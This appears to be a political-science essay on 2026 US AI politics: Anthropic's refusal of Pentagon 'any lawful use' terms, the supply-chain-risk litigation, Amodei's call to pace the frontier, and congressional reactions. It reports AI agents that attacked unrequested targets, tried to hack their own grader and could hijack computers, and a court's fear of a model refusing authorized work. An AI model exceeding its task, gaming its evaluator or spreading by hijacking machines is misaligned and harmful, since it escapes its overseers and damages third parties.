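Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a court opinion, adds that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers. But Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

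In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. Amodei refused on February 26.

Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He objected to mass surveillance on principle and said the law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mostly on technical grounds. He thought they might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted.

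Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "leftists in the media" were spreading a fake story.

So the two sides disagreed about who should decide whether the military does these things, not about whether it should do them now. The Pentagon has a reasonable argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and may choose other suppliers. But Parnell's assurance didn't fully answer him, because Amodei objected that much of what he would call mass surveillance is legal.

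Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous." An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's last offer looked like a compromise but contained legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will."

### The blacklisting and the courts

The Pentagon had threatened to do more than end the contract. It could label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which Amodei said the government had never done to an American company. Or it could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. The Pentagon chose the first:

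- **March 3:** Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk.
- **March 6:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- **Later in March:** Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic.
- **April:** The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under a 2018 procurement law.
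- **August:** Lin ruled that the blacklisting in her case was illegal.
- **September 25:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by 2 to 1.
- **October 13:** Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

Lin focused on the government's motive. In its own records, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press." She concluded in March that the government was probably punishing the company for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment forbids.

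The D.C. Circuit majority focused on the risk to the military. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On that reasoning, Anthropic's good intentions don't help it much, because a model that refuses an order causes the same trouble whatever its maker's motives.

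Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label but wouldn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

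### Who sided with whom

The judges divided partly by the party of the president who appointed them. Trump appointed Katsas and Neomi Rao, who formed the majority in Washington, and Biden appointed Lin. But another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington.

Some of Trump's supporters backed the Pentagon on the merits. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, written for a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) took the ruling to mean that the military does not have to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also reacted, abandoning a planned investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

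The surveillance question could have split both parties. Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress had already opposed the government's purchases of personal data. A libertarian Republican therefore had a reason to side with Anthropic, and a Democrat who worried about private companies overruling elected officials had a reason to side with the Pentagon. But because the dispute went to court, it is weaker evidence of how legislators behave than the vote on the state-law moratorium.

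Anthropic's rivals gained business. The Pentagon had already chosen Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok for its internal AI platform. After the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, OpenAI quickly signed a deal without the restrictions Anthropic had wanted.

The table rates how well each explanation fits the main decisions. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Decision | Values and beliefs | Incentives | Group identity |
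|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon asks all AI suppliers for "any lawful use" | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Anthropic refuses | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic instead of only ending its contract | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| OpenAI signs a deal | Partial | Strong | Partial |

Any buyer wants as few restrictions as possible, and officials may sincerely believe that suppliers shouldn't set military policy. The demand applied to every AI supplier, so dislike of Anthropic doesn't explain it well.

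Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the refusal put its business with other defense contractors at risk. The company could have hoped that a reputation for principle would attract customers and staff, and it was doing well commercially by the autumn. But refusing would have been a strange gamble for a company interested only in money, since accepting the terms would have kept the contract.

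Group identity is a plausible motive for Anthropic. Amodei reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" in 2024 and urged associates to vote for Harris. Yet Anthropic kept working for the military under Trump, and Amodei says its contracts had never allowed either of the disputed uses. The restrictions were also narrow. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said he didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Someone trying to please Trump's opponents is unlikely to have said that.

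The blacklisting is the best evidence of group identity in this dispute. An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from another supplier without blacklisting the first. The Pentagon's answer is that ending one contract would not have removed Claude, because its contractors had built Claude into their systems. But Parnell blamed leftists, and Fortune reported that the Pentagon had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex."

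Some officials had regarded Anthropic as an opponent long before February. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sacks saw signs of disloyalty in the company's hiring of former Biden officials, its links to Open Philanthropy and Amodei's decision to attend the World Economic Forum instead of Trump's inauguration. In October 2025, Sacks made the quarrel worse by publicly accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. This history explains the size of the penalty better than it explains the original demand.

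### What prompted the calls to slow down

In September, Anthropic and its competitors were on the same side. Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI moves much faster than political institutions. On September 12 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July. He wrote that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" by hijacking computers.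 He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step by itself. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.
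2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Some forms of this would need the government's help because they are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The plan would not stop companies from training new models. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because using the models available then to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk.

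Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Altman wrote that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) also counts Google's leaders among those calling for restraint. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought the fears were overblown.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but did not want the industry to regulate itself. A company in the lead gains if everyone slows down, but that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed. They may have wanted time to catch up or relief from an expensive race.

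OpenAI profited from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in the spring, then supported Anthropic's proposal in September, so rivalry alone can't explain both episodes. Commercial interest might, because a company can want both its competitor's contract and a rule that slows the two of them down.

Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought the frontier was moving too fast, they should slow themselves down, and that they didn't need Washington to hold back everyone else. A company's refusal to do this would be weak evidence that it was insincere, because if it slowed down alone and a rival took its place, it would lose its lead and the danger would remain. Sacks's argument is stronger against the leading company. If Anthropic was a few months ahead, it could have slowed the frontier by that much without falling behind anybody.

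### Trump's "hoax" and the Republican response

On September 13, during a visit to Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. The next day he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX." According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Altman had met Trump in Dallas the week before but apparently had not changed his mind.

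Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His allies in Silicon Valley were accusing the same companies of regulatory capture, which is nearly the opposite argument. Both arguments led to the same policy, which suggests that opposition to regulation united this group more than any shared view of what the companies were doing.

Trump's remark was close to a natural test of party cues, because it was blunt and every Republican in Congress had a reason to notice it. Some followed his lead. *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that Republicans on the House Science Committee responded by publicizing their investigation into possible foreign influence on opponents of data centers. But the investigation was already under way, so Trump's post can't have caused it.

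More than a dozen Republican lawmakers disagreed with Trump on the record, telling the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Thom Tillis said of the danger, "It's not a hoax." Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America." John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk" that AI could become something like an independent species with its own values. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually sided with Trump, also rejected his dismissal of the danger.

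A dozen dissenters is less than 5% of the roughly 270 Republicans who were in Congress. Reporters also look for people who disagree with the president, and many members probably avoided the question. The dissent was unusually open for this party, but it can't show what most Republicans thought.

It also doesn't show what the dissenters would vote for. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy argued that Congress had a role in regulating AI, but acknowledging a danger commits a politician to very little. Other Republicans rejected the warnings without needing Trump's guidance. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members who trusted AI but distrusted the largest AI companies and saw the warnings as a money grab. Vance took a position between Trump and the companies. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls this a "half-skeptical act"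 that could suit Republicans looking beyond Trump.

### Who moved, and after what

Most of the Republicans whose positions are easiest to identify did not change them much. Hawley had wanted limits on AI for years. He was already investigating its "existential risk" when Trump posted, and at a hearing on rogue AI at the end of September he called for companies to be liable for the harm their models cause. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said on the day of the "hoax" post that AI would need at least "light touch" regulation, while broadly praising Trump's approach.

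The clearer movements were these:

| Person | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | From independent testing and penalties in July to slower development in September | Faster AI progress and the Hugging Face attack |
| Mike Rogers, Republican Senate nominee in Michigan | To "we must slow down development" | Amodei's essay |
| House Speaker Mike Johnson | From urgency about guardrails to a voluntary framework | Trump's posts, and two more weeks of campaigning |
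| Donald Trump | From "hoax" to a task force and qualified acceptance of guardrails | Republican dissent, Hawley's hearing and the approach of the midterms |

Rogers is the best case for the values-and-beliefs explanation. He was a Trump ally who said Amodei's warning had convinced him that government needed time to catch up. But he was also running in a swing state, where many of the voters he needed were nervous about AI. He apparently spoke before Trump's posts, so he had not yet had to contradict the president on the "hoax."

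Johnson comes closest to what a party cue predicts. On Sunday, September 13, he posted that "we all have a sense of urgency" about creating guardrails. He also said on television that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution," and that he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the AI companies to meet. On Monday, after Trump's posts, he warned that legislatures tend to cover things in red tape. On Tuesday he defended Trump's "hoax" remark by narrowing it, explaining that Trump was only saying "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years."

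By the end of the month Johnson preferred voluntary rules, as Trump did. The change was small, because he had already rejected an emergency moratorium and warned against hasty legislation on Sunday. He seems to have adjusted Trump's words to fit his own position at least as much as he changed that position to match them.

Democrats had begun calling for urgent action before the "hoax" post, so they weren't simply reacting to it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and Barack Obama wanted the party to treat AI as a priority. Senator Mark Warner told Congress to act that week. But the party agreed on little beyond urgency. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Sanders and Casar wanted much more than either. Hostility to Trump could explain why all of them talked about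 AI, but not why they proposed such different remedies.

### Trump's own changes

Trump softened his language after September. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

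His policy changed less than his tone. A task force doesn't bind any company, and the condition about China could rule out almost any guardrail. He had also been less hands-off in September than his posts suggested. He boasted that month that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

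The order of events fits poorly with a simple theory of party cues. Republicans contradicted Trump in mid-September, and he moved slightly toward them in October. Zaller's later view, that leaders often guess what voters will want, fits this better than his original model does. Intelligence officials may also have shown Trump something that worried him, in which case new information would explain the change without either version of Zaller's theory.

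### The midterms as a rival cause

The election may also explain the Republican dissent. Polls that month found that most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk from AI, and Cramer objected that Trump's position was unpopular, not that it was wrong. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist quoted in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), thought politicians who took up the issue could reach voters outside their own party. Johnson attributed the alarm itself to the election, saying with 49 days to go, "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up."

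If fear of losing reelection had driven the dissent, the members most likely to lose should have been the most outspoken. Rogers fits this pattern, but the senators don't. Hawley and Cramer had won new terms in 2024, Kennedy's term runs until January 2029, and Tillis was retiring. Representative Chip Roy of Texas, another Republican who urged caution about AI, was also leaving Congress.

Incentives could also explain that pattern, however. Someone who isn't facing voters soon needs Trump's endorsement less, and so is freer to disagree with him. By mid-September nearly all the party primaries were over, so even members on the ballot had less reason to fear a Trump-backed challenger. The senators could also have been worried about their party's majority. Their statements would have been much the same whether they were motivated by belief or by incentives.

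If Trump used softer language about AI before November 3 and firmer language afterward, that would suggest he had been trying to reassure voters. His November 19 speech fits that pattern, but he still conceded that AI had "bad elements," which is milder than "hoax." Similarly, if the dissenters lose interest in AI next year, with the campaign well behind them, the election probably mattered more than they said.

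Two cases can't show how often people put loyalty first, especially when both became famous because people broke with their allies or gave something up. The Hugging Face attack, Amodei's essay, Trump's posts and the election also all happened within four months, so almost any change of position that autumn came soon after several possible causes. To separate those causes, researchers would need private statements from before September, or the same legislators' votes on similar bills before and after it.

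### The bills

Thune and Klobuchar proposed the most moderate of the main safety bills, which would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. According to Politico, the bill had reached an impasse by September 11, so Trump's "hoax" posts did not cause the initial delay. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems.

The Sanders–Casar proposal would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced AI development. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The proposal goes well beyond Amodei's plan, which would let companies keep training models. The populists and the company leaders both called for slower AI development but disagreed on how much to slow it.

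The House passed a bill on data centers' electricity costs in mid-September, then left Washington until after the election. None of the three safety proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control the schedule in both chambers but will still need Republican votes. Even if Thune, Hawley, Cramer and Kennedy all supported a safety bill, a Senate with 54 Democrats would be two votes short of ending a filibuster and nine short of overriding Trump's veto.
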